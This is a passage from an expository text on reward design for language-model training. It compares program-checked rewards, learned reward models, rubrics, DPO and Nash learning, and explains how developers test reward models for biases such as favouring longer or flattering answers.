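Developers now use several kinds of reward together. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe both human feedback and program-checked rewards as highly effective in training language models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, model judgements and program checks all matter in large-scale training. The rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using program checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

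Using different rewards for different prompts avoids some difficulties, but adding rewards for the same answer requires deciding how much weight to give each. Suppose a program that checks answers gives a correct one a reward of 1, and a reward model fitted to votes scores a charming wrong answer 0.8 above a dull correct one. The correct answer's total is then 0.2 higher. If more careful raters doubled the learned gap to 1.6, as in an earlier example, the wrong answer's total would be 0.6 higher. A developer can avoid this by counting the learned reward only for answers that pass the program's check, at least where correctness should always come first.

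Votes can also help set the weights within a rubric. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a language model given a list of criteria has to weigh them according to its own training. A reward model fitted to people's judgements on the same criteria can learn how people weigh them in different situations. Fitting this model brings back the problems of recovering a reward, but on a smaller scale, since the developer has already chosen what the reward may depend on.

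### Reasons to keep an explicit reward

A separate reward model lets developers look for mistakes before training a policy. They can change one feature of an answer, see how the score changes, and correct the data if longer or more flattering answers score higher because of those qualities. Developers can run a similar test with DPO by computing the implied reward from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. But those scores become available only as the policy trains, when it may already have learned the mistake. Nash learning gives no fixed score to a single answer, though its preference model can still compare an original answer with an edited one.

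Developers can also reuse a reward model to choose the best of several answers at inference time, score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, or train another policy, subject to the mismatches described earlier. Liu and colleagues add that developers can average several reward models or subtract a penalty where the score is uncertain, so that training is less likely to exploit one model's errors. The worst-case methods in the previous section also need a set of candidate rewards to compare.

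An explicit reward model's ability to score responses to new prompts may matter less than it seems. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO, even though PPO had also trained on additional prompts without preference labels. This was one test with models that are small by current standards, and Rafailov and colleagues leave open how well DPO generalises compared with methods that use an explicit reward.

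According to Liu and colleagues, an explicit reward model can be the better choice when votes are scarce or the assumptions may be wrong, and DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent people's preferences well. Developers who choose DPO for its simplicity can still fit a reward model to a separate set of votes and use it to test the trained policy. Answers that the two models score differently are good ones to show to people.
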